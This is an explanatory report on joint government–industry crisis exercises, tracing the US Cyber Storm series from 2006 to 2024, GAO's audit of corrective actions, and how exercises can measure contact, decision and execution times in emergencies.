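# Joint government–industry crisis exercises as tests of emergency arrangements

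## What a joint crisis exercise is and what it can test

A joint crisis exercise is a simulated emergency that a government and private companies work through together. Organisers write a scenario, such as a cyberattack that stops card payments, and reveal it gradually over hours or days. Participants respond much as they would in a real emergency. The exercise tests whether their emergency arrangements work, meaning what they have agreed in advance about whom to call, who decides and what they will do in a crisis. Governments have run such exercises for years with banks, electricity companies and technology firms. Since 2024 a few have also involved frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

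These arrangements exist because neither side can handle a large emergency alone. The company runs the system, and its engineers can isolate a server or disconnect a substation, which no ministry has the access or knowledge to do. The state has legal powers and intelligence about attackers that no company has. The news site ExecutiveGov quoted Brian Harrell, then an assistant director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, in 2020 as saying, "No one company or government agency can be expected to go it alone." Each side also has reasons to withhold information. Companies protect trade secrets and worry about liability, while agencies protect their sources. CISA's web page *Cyber Storm*, on its main exercise series, lists as one aim finding ways to share sensitive information without harming proprietary or national security interests.

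Reading such a plan will not show whether it works. Staff leave, phone numbers go out of date, and lawyers on the two sides can read the same clause differently for years without noticing. Inside one organisation, a manager can order a check of the whole chain, but no one has that authority over both a company and a ministry. The people who would have to call each other are often strangers. CISA wrote in a 2026 announcement, republished by HSToday as *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, that many players first meet their crisis counterparts at the exercise.

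After the federal government's poor response to Hurricane Katrina, the US Congress passed a law in 2006 requiring the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to hold a National Level Exercise at least every two years. According to the website Legis1, Congress also widened participation to include companies.

Three American names recur in this field:

- **CISA**, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps companies and public bodies protect critical infrastructure. It also administers the National Cyber Exercise Program. CISA runs events that range from two-hour seminars to exercises lasting several days, and it gives away ready-made scenarios that organisations can adapt.
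- **An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC)** is an industry body through which companies in one sector exchange threat information with each other and with government. Some of its work is humdrum. When FEMA revised its exercise guidance, the water sector's centre passed the news to its members in WaterISAC's *FEMA Releases Revised Exercise Program Doctrine* (2020). In an exercise or a crisis an ISAC can reach hundreds of firms that no agency has time to ring.
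- **The Traffic Light Protocol** is a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass information on. RED means the individual recipients only. AMBER allows sharing inside the recipient's organisation and with its clients where they need to know (AMBER+STRICT stops at the organisation), GREEN allows it within the wider community, and CLEAR sets no limit. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), a public report on an exercise, carries the CLEAR label. The labels matter for speed, since an engineer who receives a RED warning at night may not forward it to the executive who has to act on it.

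### Types of exercise

CISA plans its exercises using a common American doctrine, FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). FEMA sorts exercises into discussion-based ones and operations-based ones, in which people respond in real time.

The best-known discussion-based form is the tabletop exercise. A facilitator presents a scenario and poses problems to the participants, who talk through what they would do without actually doing it. FEMA advises facilitators to remind everyone that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment". A tabletop is good at exposing gaps in a plan, such as two agencies each expecting the other to warn the public. It is also cheap, and an organisation can hold one before its plan is finished.

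In a functional exercise, participants work from their own posts and use real procedures to respond to simulated events. They make calls, write orders and brief superiors under time pressure, but usually only simulate moving people and equipment. In a full-scale exercise, people and equipment actually move. An older guide from NACCHO, the American association of local health officials, describes the difference as "boots on the ground", such as firefighters who decontaminate mock victims.

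The line between functional and full-scale exercises is harder to see when the emergency is in software. The nearest equivalent of sending out fire engines is changing a live system, such as by cancelling real credentials or switching off a real service. Organisers of cyber exercises also use the terms loosely. CISA calls Cyber Storm, its national cyber exercise, "full-scale", but writes in the same announcement that the exercise never touches live systems. By FEMA's definitions, that makes it closer to a functional exercise.

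FEMA also describes a simpler exercise, the drill, in which one organisation practises a single operation. It is the only exercise type for which FEMA expressly lists measurement against established standards as a characteristic. A drill is enough for an organisation to check whether its night-time phone list works.

### From objectives to improvement plan

Planners start by setting objectives, which FEMA says should be specific, measurable and time-bound. In its example, the staff of a fictional Central City must receive, write and send out a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification, using the city's own alert system and following its emergency plan. Planners then choose a scenario that will test those objectives. When several organisations take part, each can sign an "extent of play agreement" that sets out how far it will participate, so a company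 can exclude its most sensitive procedures in advance.

The planners then write a master scenario events list, a timetable of everything that should happen. Many of its entries are injects, scripted messages or events that prompt the players to respond. Each inject has a scenario time, a sender, a recipient, the text of the message and the response that the planners expect. On the day, controllers send the injects from a control cell. Some controllers sit in a simulation cell, where they play people and organisations that are not taking part, such as a journalist, a foreign ministry or a supplier. An exercise can need many staff. For the ninth Cyber Storm, CISA brought together about a hundred planners at its headquarters.

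During play, evaluators compare what the players do with the expected actions. If a player misses an important action, the controllers can send a "contingency inject", a second prompt that gives the player another chance. This keeps the exercise moving and lets everybody practise the later steps. It can also hide the original miss, which may be the most useful finding because players would get no second prompt in a real emergency. Evaluators therefore have to record the miss, and readers of the results should check whether they did.

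As soon as play ends, the players hold a "hotwash", a group debrief on what went well and badly. Controllers and evaluators hold a separate debrief. The evaluators then reconstruct the sequence of events, compare it with the plans and look for the cause of each discrepancy. Their findings go into the after-action report, the written account of what happened, what failed and what should change. Senior leaders from the participating organisations review the draft, and participants meet to seek consensus on the strengths and weaknesses it lists. The review catches factual errors, but it also gives the organisations under examination a say in the wording of the final report.

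The last product is the improvement plan, a list of corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline. In FEMA's sample plan, Central City responds to confusion among the agencies that handle chemical spills by promising a seminar on roles and authorities, with planning deadlines of 90 and 105 days. The city could meet both deadlines without finding out whether the agencies were still confused. Elsewhere in its doctrine, FEMA tells organisations to validate their corrective actions, and for a problem like this that means running the same situation again.

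In a Federal Register notice (2026), FEMA proposed to keep collecting after-action reports and improvement plans on its standard forms, which some of its grant programmes require. The notice lists state, local and tribal governments as respondents, but not companies, so the person responsible for a corrective action at a company must meet whatever requirements its management or regulator sets.

### Contact, decision and execution time

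A response to an emergency call has three parts, and each takes time. Contact time runs from the first attempt to call until the caller reaches someone who can act. Decision time runs from there until a person with decision authority, the recognised power to order or approve an emergency action, gives the order. Execution time runs from the order until the action takes effect. The total is their sum:

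response time = contact time + decision time + execution time

Before any of this, someone has to notice the problem. An exercise rarely measures how long that takes, because participants learn of the problem from the first inject.

Suppose at 2 a.m. on a Sunday an analyst at a government cyber centre sees attackers using a company's AI model to break into hospital networks. She wants a model restriction, which is an emergency limit on a deployed model. Such a restriction can range from blocking one user to withdrawing the model.

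An official may be unable to reach the right person at the company at first. The phone number in her file belongs to a policy manager who left in the spring, and the security mailbox sends an automatic reply. At 5 a.m. she finds an engineer who has the authority to block the accounts and does so in ten minutes.

Alternatively, the government may reach the company quickly but wait hours for a decision. The company has a duty contact, a named person or desk that can be reached at any hour and can start the response, and he answers at 2.01. He is not authorised to cut off a paying customer. The two executives who are authorised cannot agree whether the government is asking or ordering, and their lawyer wants to see evidence that the analyst is not allowed to show. They do not approve the block until 5.00.

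Or an executive approves it at 2.10, but the engineers then discover that the model also runs on a cloud provider's servers, where they cannot block anyone. The attackers continue until the provider's staff step in at 5.00.

The hospitals lose about three hours in every version, but each version requires a different repair. The company needs a current phone list in the first version and a written delegation of authority in the second. In the version with the cloud provider, it needs a technical control that reaches every copy of the model, and a contract to match. Evaluators could not identify the right repair from a single figure for the whole response. FEMA's model objective has the same weakness. If Central City took 40 minutes to issue its alert instead of 15, evaluators could tell from the total that something had failed, but not whether the message had sat unread or the draft had waited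 for a signature. To locate the delay, they need a time stamp at each handover.

The type of exercise limits which times can be recorded. The table is based on FEMA's definitions of each type, and what each type can measure follows from those definitions.

| Exercise | Contact time | Decision time | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | None: everyone is already in the room | A rough idea, without real pressure | Participants' estimates only |
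| Drill | Yes, if the drill is a call | Seldom | Yes, if the drill is the technical action |
| Functional | Yes, if players use their real numbers and channels | Yes | Usually simulated |
| Full-scale | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes, for whatever participants really carry out |

Recorded contact times are misleading for agencies that decline to take part in an exercise. A controller in the simulation cell answers on the agency's behalf, immediately and from a script, so the log shows a fast contact even though nobody called the agency itself.

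### Rehearsal and test

Many crisis exercises are rehearsals, although the people who run them often call them tests. In a rehearsal, participants learn the plan, meet their counterparts and practise their parts, whereas a test is something they can fail. ISO's *Societal security* (2013), an international standard on exercises, lists learning and cooperation as separate objectives from testing. According to notes from another ISO guideline, reproduced on the business continuity wiki BCMpedia, an exercise of any format is a test if the body that commissions it attaches a pass-or-fail expectation to one of its aims. The notes say this expectation can apply to people and teams as well as to machines.

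Some official guidance uses "test" more narrowly. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US standards institute NIST, reserves "test" for systems and their components and uses "exercise" for plans. Yet its first example of a test is checking whether a call tree, in which each person rings the next, can be completed within a prescribed time. A call tree consists mostly of people, so the wider ISO usage seems more practical for emergency arrangements.

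Rehearsal is valuable. An official who has already met a company's security chief will probably spend less time establishing who is calling during an emergency. But participants' satisfaction doesn't show whether such practice improves performance in real emergencies, which is a separate, empirical question. The results section of the announcement that HSToday republished quotes past participants, including a state agency's representative who said the exercise had improved the agency's posture tenfold, but it doesn't describe any measurements.

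A test asks more of its organisers. They have to set the standard beforehand, because after the event almost any time can look reasonable. FEMA's format for a "capability target" would serve: a task, the scale on which participants must perform it, and a time limit. For the 2 a.m. call, the government and the company might agree that the analyst must reach someone able to act within 15 minutes, that a decision must follow within 30 more, and that the block must take effect within an hour of the decision. (The figures are only illustrative; the right ones depend on how fast the harm spreads.)

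Players must also use the phone numbers, mailboxes and secure channels in the actual plan. If planners give them a newly compiled directory instead, the exercise does not test whether the plan's contact routes work.

Observers should be independent of the people they assess, but FEMA's doctrine is fairly permissive about this. The planning team represents the participating organisations, and its leader appoints the lead evaluator. When staff are short, planners may also be players, and controllers may also be evaluators. This hardly matters in a rehearsal, but in a test it means that someone who wrote the plan, or who has just prompted a struggling player, may also be assessing the result. Observers also have to record times as events happen, because players relying on memory will not agree on when an order came.

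An exercise can apply its standard to the arrangement rather than to individuals. For example, "The duty desk did not answer within 15 minutes" records a failed test without naming anyone. This responds to a fair concern about blame. People who expect a bad mark hide their mistakes, so FEMA wants evaluators to observe without attributing remarks to individuals. A company may also refuse to take part if a failure could reach its regulator or the press.

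Timing is harder to get right. Participants know the date of most large exercises months ahead, so the right people are awake, at their desks and expecting a call. Contact times from such an exercise are therefore best cases. A no-notice test, in which the organisers don't tell participants when it will happen, removes that advantage. Testing the first link in the contact chain this way can take just one timed call to the duty number at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

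## Cyber Storm from 2006 to 2010 and the audit of its lessons

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) held the first three Cyber Storm exercises in February 2006, March 2008 and September 2010, before CISA existed, and published a report on each. The reports describe in some detail who could not reach whom, but give hardly any times. After the second exercise, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked how much DHS had done about the faults that players had exposed in the first, and published its findings in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), report GAO-08-825.

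### Cyber Storm I

According to DHS's *Cyber Storm Exercise Report* (2006), over 100 public and private organisations took part, from more than 60 locations and five countries. They included eleven information technology companies, seven electricity companies, two airlines, one financial firm, three US states and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. For telecommunications, the participant list has only the sector's ISAC and a simulation cell, so a player who rang a phone company was probably talking to a controller. GAO put the cost at about $3.7 million.

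The fictional attackers were a loose, well-financed coalition of "hacktivists" opposed to globalisation. They attacked energy, transport and computer systems and several governments at once, and fed misleading stories to the news media. Controllers at the Secret Service's headquarters in Washington sent players over 700 injects by email and telephone, and the players sent each other thousands of messages. The players had to share information to see that a utility's breached computers and a state's failing welfare system were part of the same campaign.

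In one example from DHS, the chief information security officer of an unnamed state learned that hackers had broken into a database of medical records. State computer systems for services ranging from welfare to licences were also failing. The officer asked the states' shared ISAC and learned that six other states had similar problems. The governor concluded that someone was coordinating the attacks, opened the state's emergency operations centre and reported to DHS.

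Exercises rarely test whether players notice a problem, but here the planners left players to discover that the incidents were connected. Most players did not make the connection. DHS found that they coped well with single attacks but treated most incidents as "individual and discrete events". A company that believes it has an ordinary virus will clean its machines and see no reason to call the government.

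The Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), the DHS unit that collected incident reports and issued warnings, was the obvious place to spot the pattern, but players swamped it with email. It was also lending technical experts to the National Cyber Response Coordination Group (the "response group" from here on), a committee of federal agencies for major cyber incidents that had too few experts of its own. DHS concluded that lending them made it harder for US-CERT to keep up with incoming reports. Players also complained of receiving several alerts about one problem, and wanted a single source of information.

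Players who had no earlier relationship with an organisation struggled to work out whom to call there, and then had to win a stranger's trust during a crisis. Where procedures were clear and players understood them, DHS called the responses "timely and well coordinated", but it did not say how timely they were.

The response group and a second committee, made up of senior federal executives, both met, and their assessment contributed to a rise in the national threat level. But people in government and industry did not properly understand what would cause the two bodies to convene or what would happen after they did. Companies lacked a good connection to the response group. Agencies also struggled to share classified information, and DHS called for procedures to remove the secret parts and share the rest.

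### Cyber Storm II

DHS held the second exercise on 10–14 March 2008, at a cost of about $6.4 million. DHS's *Cyber Storm II Final Report* (2009) lists 18 federal agencies, nine states, five countries and over 40 companies among the participants. In this scenario, attackers forged digital certificates, which web browsers use to recognise genuine sites, and attacked the servers and routers that carry internet and telephone traffic. Phone calls failed erratically across the country, and players had to reach one another while their usual channels were unreliable.

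Some changes made after the first exercise had worked. The civilian cyber response teams of the five countries had set up a shared online tool for exchanging information, and they used it effectively in 2008. DHS judged that written procedures had improved dramatically. One agency official told GAO that the exercises were invaluable because they let the agency update its call lists.

Other players still had trouble with basic communication. One private-sector participant told GAO they had not known how to contact US-CERT, and another said players had not learned that US-CERT had raised its alert level. There was also a complaint that information from companies reached DHS but apparently never reached its decision-makers. GAO interviewed officials from three federal departments, three industry sectors and one body representing the states, and cautioned that their views might not represent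 those of other participants.

DHS described confusion over alert levels, which several organisations changed during the exercise, each using its own scale. A player might hear of severity level 4 from US-CERT, threat level orange from DHS, AlertCon 2 from the IT industry's ISAC and INFOCON 3 from the military, and not know how these compared. Some organisations kept emergency communication equipment where responders could not easily get at it, and some staff did not know how to use it.

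One company found a fix for a widespread attack but was unsure whether it could legally share it, and eventually passed it on verbally. DHS wrote that the company's unfamiliarity with its legal protections "potentially delayed" distribution, and advised organisations to get legal guidance before a crisis. Any delay came from deciding whether to share the fix, since the company already had it and knew whom to tell. DHS did not estimate the length of the delay.

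### The 2008 audit

DHS had drawn up 66 corrective activities in response to the eight findings of the first exercise. GAO's auditors checked those that DHS reported as complete by reading revised procedures and records of new hires, and by visiting US-CERT to see the changes to its network and technology. By June 2008, 28 months after the exercise, GAO could confirm that 42 activities were complete. DHS reported one more as complete but could not provide evidence for it. Another 16 were under way, with no completion dates, and seven were still only planned.

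Nextgov's *Watchdog agency cites flaws in DHS cybersecurity program* (2008) put the number of completed activities at 43, including the one whose completion was unproven. That activity involved planning a substantial role for intelligence and law enforcement in the run-up to Cyber Storm II. Law enforcement officials who took part in the exercise told GAO that other participants may not have been reporting crimes to them properly, which made it hard to test an investigation.

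The table shows GAO's count for each finding. DHS assigned many activities to more than one finding, so the rows add up to 121. The unproven activity counts as complete under "Coordination of responses".

| Finding from 2006 | Activities | Complete | Under way or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency groups | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| Contingency planning, risk and roles | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Connecting incidents across sectors | 16 | 9 | 7 |
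| Access to information | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Coordination of responses | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Public communication | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Processes, tools and technology | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| The exercise programme | 11 | 9 | 2 |

DHS completed 42 of the 66 activities, but they varied greatly in importance. The 42 included buying 15 satellite phones and holding Cyber Storm II. One of the nine completed activities for connecting incidents was improving an email link so that spam filters would not catch the exercise's injects. DHS had only planned to move US-CERT's incident records to a database where analysts could correlate them and to fill the unit's vacant posts, although these two activities addressed the main problems of 2006 much more directly.

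Many of the unfinished activities needed someone else's agreement. DHS could buy phones by itself, but it needed companies to cooperate to organise a private-sector counterpart to the response group or to align procedures with several ISACs. Similarly, DHS had finished its work on a list of public and private experts but was still trying to identify the response group's counterparts in allied countries.

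GAO recommended that DHS schedule and finish the remaining activities before the next Cyber Storm. DHS agreed in a letter of 22 August 2008, but argued that end dates did not suit much of the work because it was long-term, continuous or dependent on outsiders. DHS said it had completed further activities since receiving the draft audit, bringing the total to over 70 per cent, and asked GAO to update the count. GAO declined because DHS had not supplied enough evidence.

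The auditors accepted that some activities would take time or involve others, but thought most were finite. For example, DHS could set a date for issuing guidance to ISACs on public statements. Its own exercise rules also required a time frame for every corrective action. GAO's position seems stronger, because a department that needs companies to agree to a procedure can still set a date for sending them a draft.

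GAO repeated its criticism in *Working with the Private Sector and Other Levels of Government to Protect Cyber Critical Infrastructures*, which also summarised a separate review of US-CERT's everyday work. That review had found that US-CERT's warnings were "not consistently actionable or timely", so the extreme scenario alone did not explain the weakness that players met in the exercises.

Evidence like the 2008 audit is rare. After most exercises, the organisers publish a list of faults and perhaps a promise to correct them, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone did. In this case GAO, a separate body, took DHS's own list, asked for proof and published how many of the promised corrections had been made. That count is an indirect measure of improvement, because GAO could confirm that DHS had rewritten a procedure but not that the new procedure got a call answered sooner. It also covers only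 DHS's activities, not any fixes the companies had planned.

DHS and GAO drew different conclusions from recurring faults. GAO warned that until DHS finished its corrections, it risked wasting resources on exercises that repeated the lessons of 2006. Ten months later, in its report on the second exercise, DHS wrote that similar findings would emerge from every exercise and called this pattern "desirable and to be expected". It reasoned that the community of players was growing and that one finding can have several causes. The point about growth has some merit, since a company that joined in 2008 had not had the practice of 2006. But DHS did not report the results of newcomers and veterans separately, so it could not show that newcomers accounted for the repeated faults.

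### Cyber Storm III and the draft national plan

In 2006 players worked under a cyber annex to the general National Response Plan. In 2008 DHS found that ambiguities in national doctrine hampered communication between senior leaders. By September 2010 a drafting group had produced an interim version of a dedicated National Cyber Incident Response Plan, and DHS used the third Cyber Storm to test it.

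DHS's *Cyber Storm III Final Report* (2011) counts about 2,000 players, controllers and evaluators from eight cabinet-level departments, 13 states, 12 international partners and about 60 companies and coordination bodies. The exercise ran from 27 September to 1 October 2010. During live play, from Tuesday morning to Thursday afternoon, the controllers sent out more than 1,500 scripted injects.

DHS says the plan called for it to maintain a common picture of any attack through a new operations centre, the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, with help from other agencies, companies and foreign partners. The Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which included companies, was a forum where senior people could share information and make decisions. A DHS official, the assistant secretary for cybersecurity and communications, consulted the group and then decided whether to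 change the national cyber alert level.

Companies now had seats on the main coordinating body, which partly answered a complaint from 2006. But it was still not settled who leads, and players lacked a common understanding of which federal bodies had authority to do what and where those authorities overlapped. DHS listed the "lead authority" associated with the alert level among the questions still to be addressed. The Unified Coordination Group's duties also needed defining, including which matters were for senior members and which for staff, and when it would hold its conference calls.

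Some of the confusion arose because DHS had sent the interim plan to participants outside the drafting group only in the weeks before the exercise, and many did not yet know it in detail. The exercise was useful for finding gaps in the draft, but it could not show how well people trained in the plan would have carried it out.

Readers can partly time one decision from the report. By the end of Tuesday, the first day of play, watch staff at the operations centre had recommended that DHS raise the alert level from 4 ("guarded") to 3 ("elevated"). The assistant secretary did so on Wednesday morning, raised it again to 2 ("substantial") that afternoon as the attacks worsened, and then notified the White House, the Secretary of Homeland Security and Congress. The centre issued a notice shortly afterwards. The first decision therefore took roughly a night, but DHS gives no clock times, so it is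 impossible to tell whether the assistant secretary was waiting for evidence, for the group to meet or for the morning.

The new alert levels had less effect than they should have because many players didn't know why the level had changed or what they were supposed to do. The operations centre did not notify everyone consistently, and players often learned of a change from media articles.

In 2010, players and evaluators also still found it hard to see the combined effect of attacks that looked unrelated. The attacks had a common origin, because the adversary in the scenario had compromised the internet's address system and the certificates that computers use to recognise each other. Electricity companies could no longer monitor parts of the grid, and attackers disrupted the ordering systems of chemical and transport companies. Reports of these incidents reached the operations centre in different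 formats and by different routes.

Government bodies often sent out raw information that dealt with one kind of attack at a time, and many companies hardly knew it existed. Some players who received the centre's situation reports assumed they were complete and stopped looking elsewhere. A player who missed the wider picture could do real damage with a routine repair, because malware in the scenario cut infected computers off from the network when staff followed their usual recovery procedures.

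DHS saw progress since 2006 in how participants built a shared picture of events, although later Cyber Storm exercises exposed similar faults. It did not say which of the 66 activities had contributed, or whether US-CERT had received its new incident database. Planners found that the government's cyber centres still had no tool for working together on a shared picture in real time.

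## Cyber Storm from 2011 to 2026

DHS, and later CISA, continued the series after 2010. Cyber Storm IV included 15 smaller exercises for states and other groups, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022), the public report on a later exercise. Cyber Storm V followed in 2016 and Cyber Storm VI in 2018. About 2,000 players from some 210 organisations took part remotely in the next exercise, in August 2020. CISA (2020) announced it as Cyber Storm VII but later called it Cyber Storm 2020.

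In 2016 the government published the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which players had tried out in draft in 2010. A presidential directive, PPD-41, divides the federal response among three lead agencies. CISA helps victims protect and restore their systems, the FBI investigates the attackers, and a centre under the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. Even so, players in 2022 and 2024 were still unsure who leads.

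### Cyber Storm VIII in 2022

Live play ran from 8 a.m. on Tuesday 8 March 2022 to 4 p.m. that Thursday. CISA counted more than 2,000 participants, including 33 federal bodies, nine states, 15 partner nations and over 100 companies. In the scenario, an attacker called Network Controller used a previously unknown software flaw to enter both office networks and the systems that run industrial machinery, then locked them with ransomware. Some of the intrusions began on employees' home networks. Plants closed, water quality suffered, and rail and bus services broke down.

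In the 2022 exercise, the national plan had "limited impact or influence" on how companies responded. Participants pointed out that it was older than CISA and said it did not fully explain how CISA and the FBI divide the work when they set up joint coordination or send out information. States used the plan more, as a model for their own, but they wanted to know what help they could expect. Congress had already told CISA to update the plan every two years. By September 2024, when CISA published its report on the next exercise, it had still not released a new draft for public comment, so participants in the 2024 exercise worked under the same plan.

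Official warnings had improved. During the exercise, seven agencies from five countries wrote a joint advisory, the first in any Cyber Storm, and CISA explained it to participants on a conference call. This came close to the single source of information that players had asked for in 2006. CISA took the advisory as proof that the process for drafting and approving such warnings had matured since 2020, but did not say how long the agencies took to produce it.

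Intelligence agencies ran a classified companion exercise, Ice Storm, at the same time. They passed information to the main exercise in "tearline" reports, in which the text below a marked line can be shared with people who have no security clearance. The method worked, although players said agencies still had trouble declassifying useful information in time.

Many players did not know how far the attack had spread, and learned some of this from the exercise's simulated social media. Some said that their own senior leaders might have reacted more slowly without news coverage of attacks on other organisations. Controllers supplied that coverage, but in a real emergency the press might know nothing for days, and a company that relies on headlines to alert its executives would lose that time.

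Contact between the ISACs and the government was also incomplete. Analysts from different sectors' ISACs coordinated through their national council, but nobody had defined how serious an incident must be before the council's leaders should hold calls with CISA. The exercise's three-day length made this contact harder to test, because an ISAC normally works on a problem with its own members before it turns to federal agencies, and there was too little time for both.

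Some companies could not spare their senior leaders because of real incidents that week. They booked discussions in advance, simulated the leaders' decisions or let deputies decide, which gave the deputies useful practice. But discussions booked in advance did not test how long it would take to reach an executive on a Sunday night.

### Cyber Storm IX in 2024

CISA held the ninth exercise in April 2024, after about 18 months of planning. It had over 2,200 participants, including 35 federal departments and agencies, 11 partner nations and more than 100 companies. CISA also counted 13 states, although three of them only observed and another three only attended a seminar.

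The exercise concentrated on food and agriculture, a sector that earlier exercises had largely neglected. Thirty companies and trade bodies from the sector took part, including Kroger, Tyson Foods and Coca-Cola. The fictional attackers, the NS9 Snakes, exploited mistakes in how organisations had set up cloud services rented from providers such as Amazon Web Services. Once inside, they could take full control of an organisation's cloud systems. According to CISA's summary, republished by HSToday, deliveries to shops slowed, payment systems failed at grocery chains, and the public grew confused as the media reported delays and errors.

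Many organisations found that their staff still did not know whom to contact about an incident, and CISA wrote that this led to "confusion and critical lost time". Others found that their main means of communication no longer worked and that they had not recorded a second one. New staff at the help desk, or the absence of the one person who could lead a response, could hold up a whole organisation. It was also unclear which CISA office foreign governments should contact first, because several deal with international partners.

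Reporting an attack took a lot of work, even for players who knew whom to tell. A victim may have to send similar reports to CISA, the FBI, its ISAC and the federal agency responsible for its sector. If attackers hit several departments of one state government, the state might have to inform the Treasury about its tax office, the Department of Health and Human Services about its health agency, and two more federal departments about its transport systems. Participants wanted one portal and one agency as the first point of contact, and they wanted the government to pass reports on to everyone else.

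They named CISA as the logical choice for a single first contact. CISA wrote the report and would gain from this arrangement, so readers may want to discount the suggestion a little. The case for a single first contact is strong whichever agency takes the role, because filling in several forms takes staff away from repairs.

Players also heard nothing back after reporting an incident and did not know what the government would do with the information. Many said a personal acknowledgement would encourage them to report sooner and in more detail. The lack of a reply also makes contact time hard to measure, because players cannot tell whether their report has reached anyone who can act.

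Some delays arose because company staff had to consult executives and lawyers, who worried about liability and reputation, before they could report. CISA had left out the reporting duties it was drafting under a 2022 law because they were not yet in force, so the exercise could not show whether a legal obligation would shorten these discussions.

Restrictions on sharing also slowed information down. ISACs complained that after they passed a member's information to the government, they were sometimes asked not to share it with other members. Participants, including some from federal and intelligence agencies, agreed that discussions about sensitivity labels such as the Traffic Light Protocol were "unnecessarily drawn out". Much of the material was already public or had originally come from companies. The complaint is more credible because the agencies were criticising their own practice.

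CISA's last finding was that established relationships are "key to effective coordination". Players who already knew their cloud provider's support staff benefited, and states preferred to deal with people they knew at CISA's regional offices. The finding is plausible, but it rests on what participants said. CISA did not compare how quickly acquaintances and strangers answered each other. Relying on acquaintances is also risky because they change jobs and go on holiday, so an emergency arrangement needs a duty contact who will respond to a stranger.

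### The cloud provider's limited view

Cloud providers and their customers divide security work under what the industry calls the shared responsibility model. The provider secures the underlying infrastructure, and the customer decides who can log in, what each account may do and how to configure the services it rents. The attackers in Cyber Storm IX exploited customers' errors in writing software and managing accounts.

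Many customers were surprised by how little the provider could see. Providers design their services without a view into a customer's "workload", the programs and data the customer runs on them. In an emergency, the provider can share information from its logs and advise on restoring service, but it knows little about what a customer's systems contain or what the attackers may have exposed. The provider can warn all its customers about a widespread flaw, but the customer has to detect and handle most intrusions because the provider cannot discover them all.

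An official who calls the provider first may therefore reach a competent person quickly but learn little about the damage. She also needs to speak to the customer, whom the provider may be reluctant to name for confidentiality reasons. The same division could make it harder to restrict a model that runs on another company's cloud, because the cloud company might have to stop the model without being able to see whether its use is harmful.

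Customers' ability to detect attacks was also limited. CISA noted that some providers had drawn criticism for offering basic security logs only with more expensive products. Customers without those logs may not notice an attack, and the provider cannot detect it for them.

The exercise included a small test of contact between cloud providers and their customers. Employees of the providers sat in the simulation cell, ready to help customers investigate, and received "considerably fewer inquiries than anticipated". CISA offered several possible reasons. Some organisations had not discovered that their problem involved the cloud by the time play ended, some had their own cloud specialists and may not have needed help, and others rented their cloud services through a reseller and had no direct contact at the provider. An organisation with its own specialists may have responded well, but one that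 had not traced its problem to the cloud had failed before it could seek the provider's help. CISA concluded, with reservations, that organisations "are not quick to engage" their provider, but it could not say how slow they are.

Most participants had not read their contracts with the provider closely before the exercise. Some learned only during it how long it could take to regain a locked account and what documents they would need to prove it was theirs. They could have checked these details beforehand, and the details would directly affect how quickly they could act in a real attack.

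### The Cyber Unified Coordination Group

For a major attack, the federal government can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body that brings together the agencies responding to it. CISA says the group's task is to "coordinate and synchronize resources", and does not describe it giving orders to a company in either the 2022 or the 2024 exercise. The 2010 group of the same name belonged to the draft plan and worked somewhat differently.

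In 2022 the group formed "organically" for the first time in the series, as a result of how the incidents escalated during play. Its members held several conference calls a day and sent reports to public and private organisations. On the last day they briefed the real Cyber Response Group, a committee of federal agencies that the National Security Council convenes at the White House. In the same week, a real coordination group was dealing with events outside the exercise. CISA recognised that the government might have to run two such groups at once, but the players did not practise doing so.

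Two years later the players got less far. CISA set out the steps they followed:

1. CISA and other agencies scored the severity of the attack and rated it High, or orange.
2. Officials from CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which it works with companies, briefed the Cyber Response Group.
3. The Cyber Response Group recommended forming a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. It added that an attack of this size should really rate Severe, or red.
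4. The activation was "notional". Players treated the group as formed, but time ran out before they could see its full activation or what the agencies would do next.

CISA lists the notional activation of the group among the exercise's achievements, but it was a weaker test than in 2022, when the group actually met. Companies and government bodies both said afterwards that they needed to know what the government would do once such a group existed, and the exercise ended before they could find out. CISA found that federal coordination mechanisms were "not well understood".

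Three days of play were evidently too short to get from the first attack to a working group, perhaps because the agencies decided slowly or because the planners scheduled the decisive events too late. Time stamps for the scoring, the briefing and the recommendation would show which, but CISA did not publish any.

A shortage of people and resources also affected the result, because it kept some important agencies from contributing to the severity score and gave players less opportunity to practise reporting to the FBI. CISA called this a significant concern, since agencies could be just as stretched in a real crisis. Federal policy was at the time giving a larger role to the agencies that oversee particular sectors. But both these agencies and the companies in their sectors said that, with a few exceptions such as defence, the agencies had neither the knowledge nor the resources to help coordinate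 a technical response.

### Recurring findings and missing times

The table compares the main findings on contact, leadership and speed with those of the first three exercises.

| Problem | 2006–2010 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right contact | Players did not know whom to call | No separate finding; contact guides recommended | Staff "not familiar with who they should contact" |
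| Reporting to government | Reports arrived by different routes | No separate finding | "Similar reports to multiple federal agencies" |
| Who leads | Federal authorities overlapped | Plan "does not fully outline" CISA and FBI roles | Mechanisms "not well understood" |
| Coordination group | Duties undefined | Met, with "several daily conference calls" | "Notional activation" |
| Releasing sensitive information | Agencies struggled to share it | "Challenges remain" | Deliberation "unnecessarily drawn out" |
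| Seeing the whole attack | Players treated incidents separately | Players "often unaware of the tactical scope" | Foreign partners lacked "comprehensive understanding" |
| Warnings and alert levels | Duplicate alerts, rival scales | First joint advisory | Agencies disagreed on the severity score |

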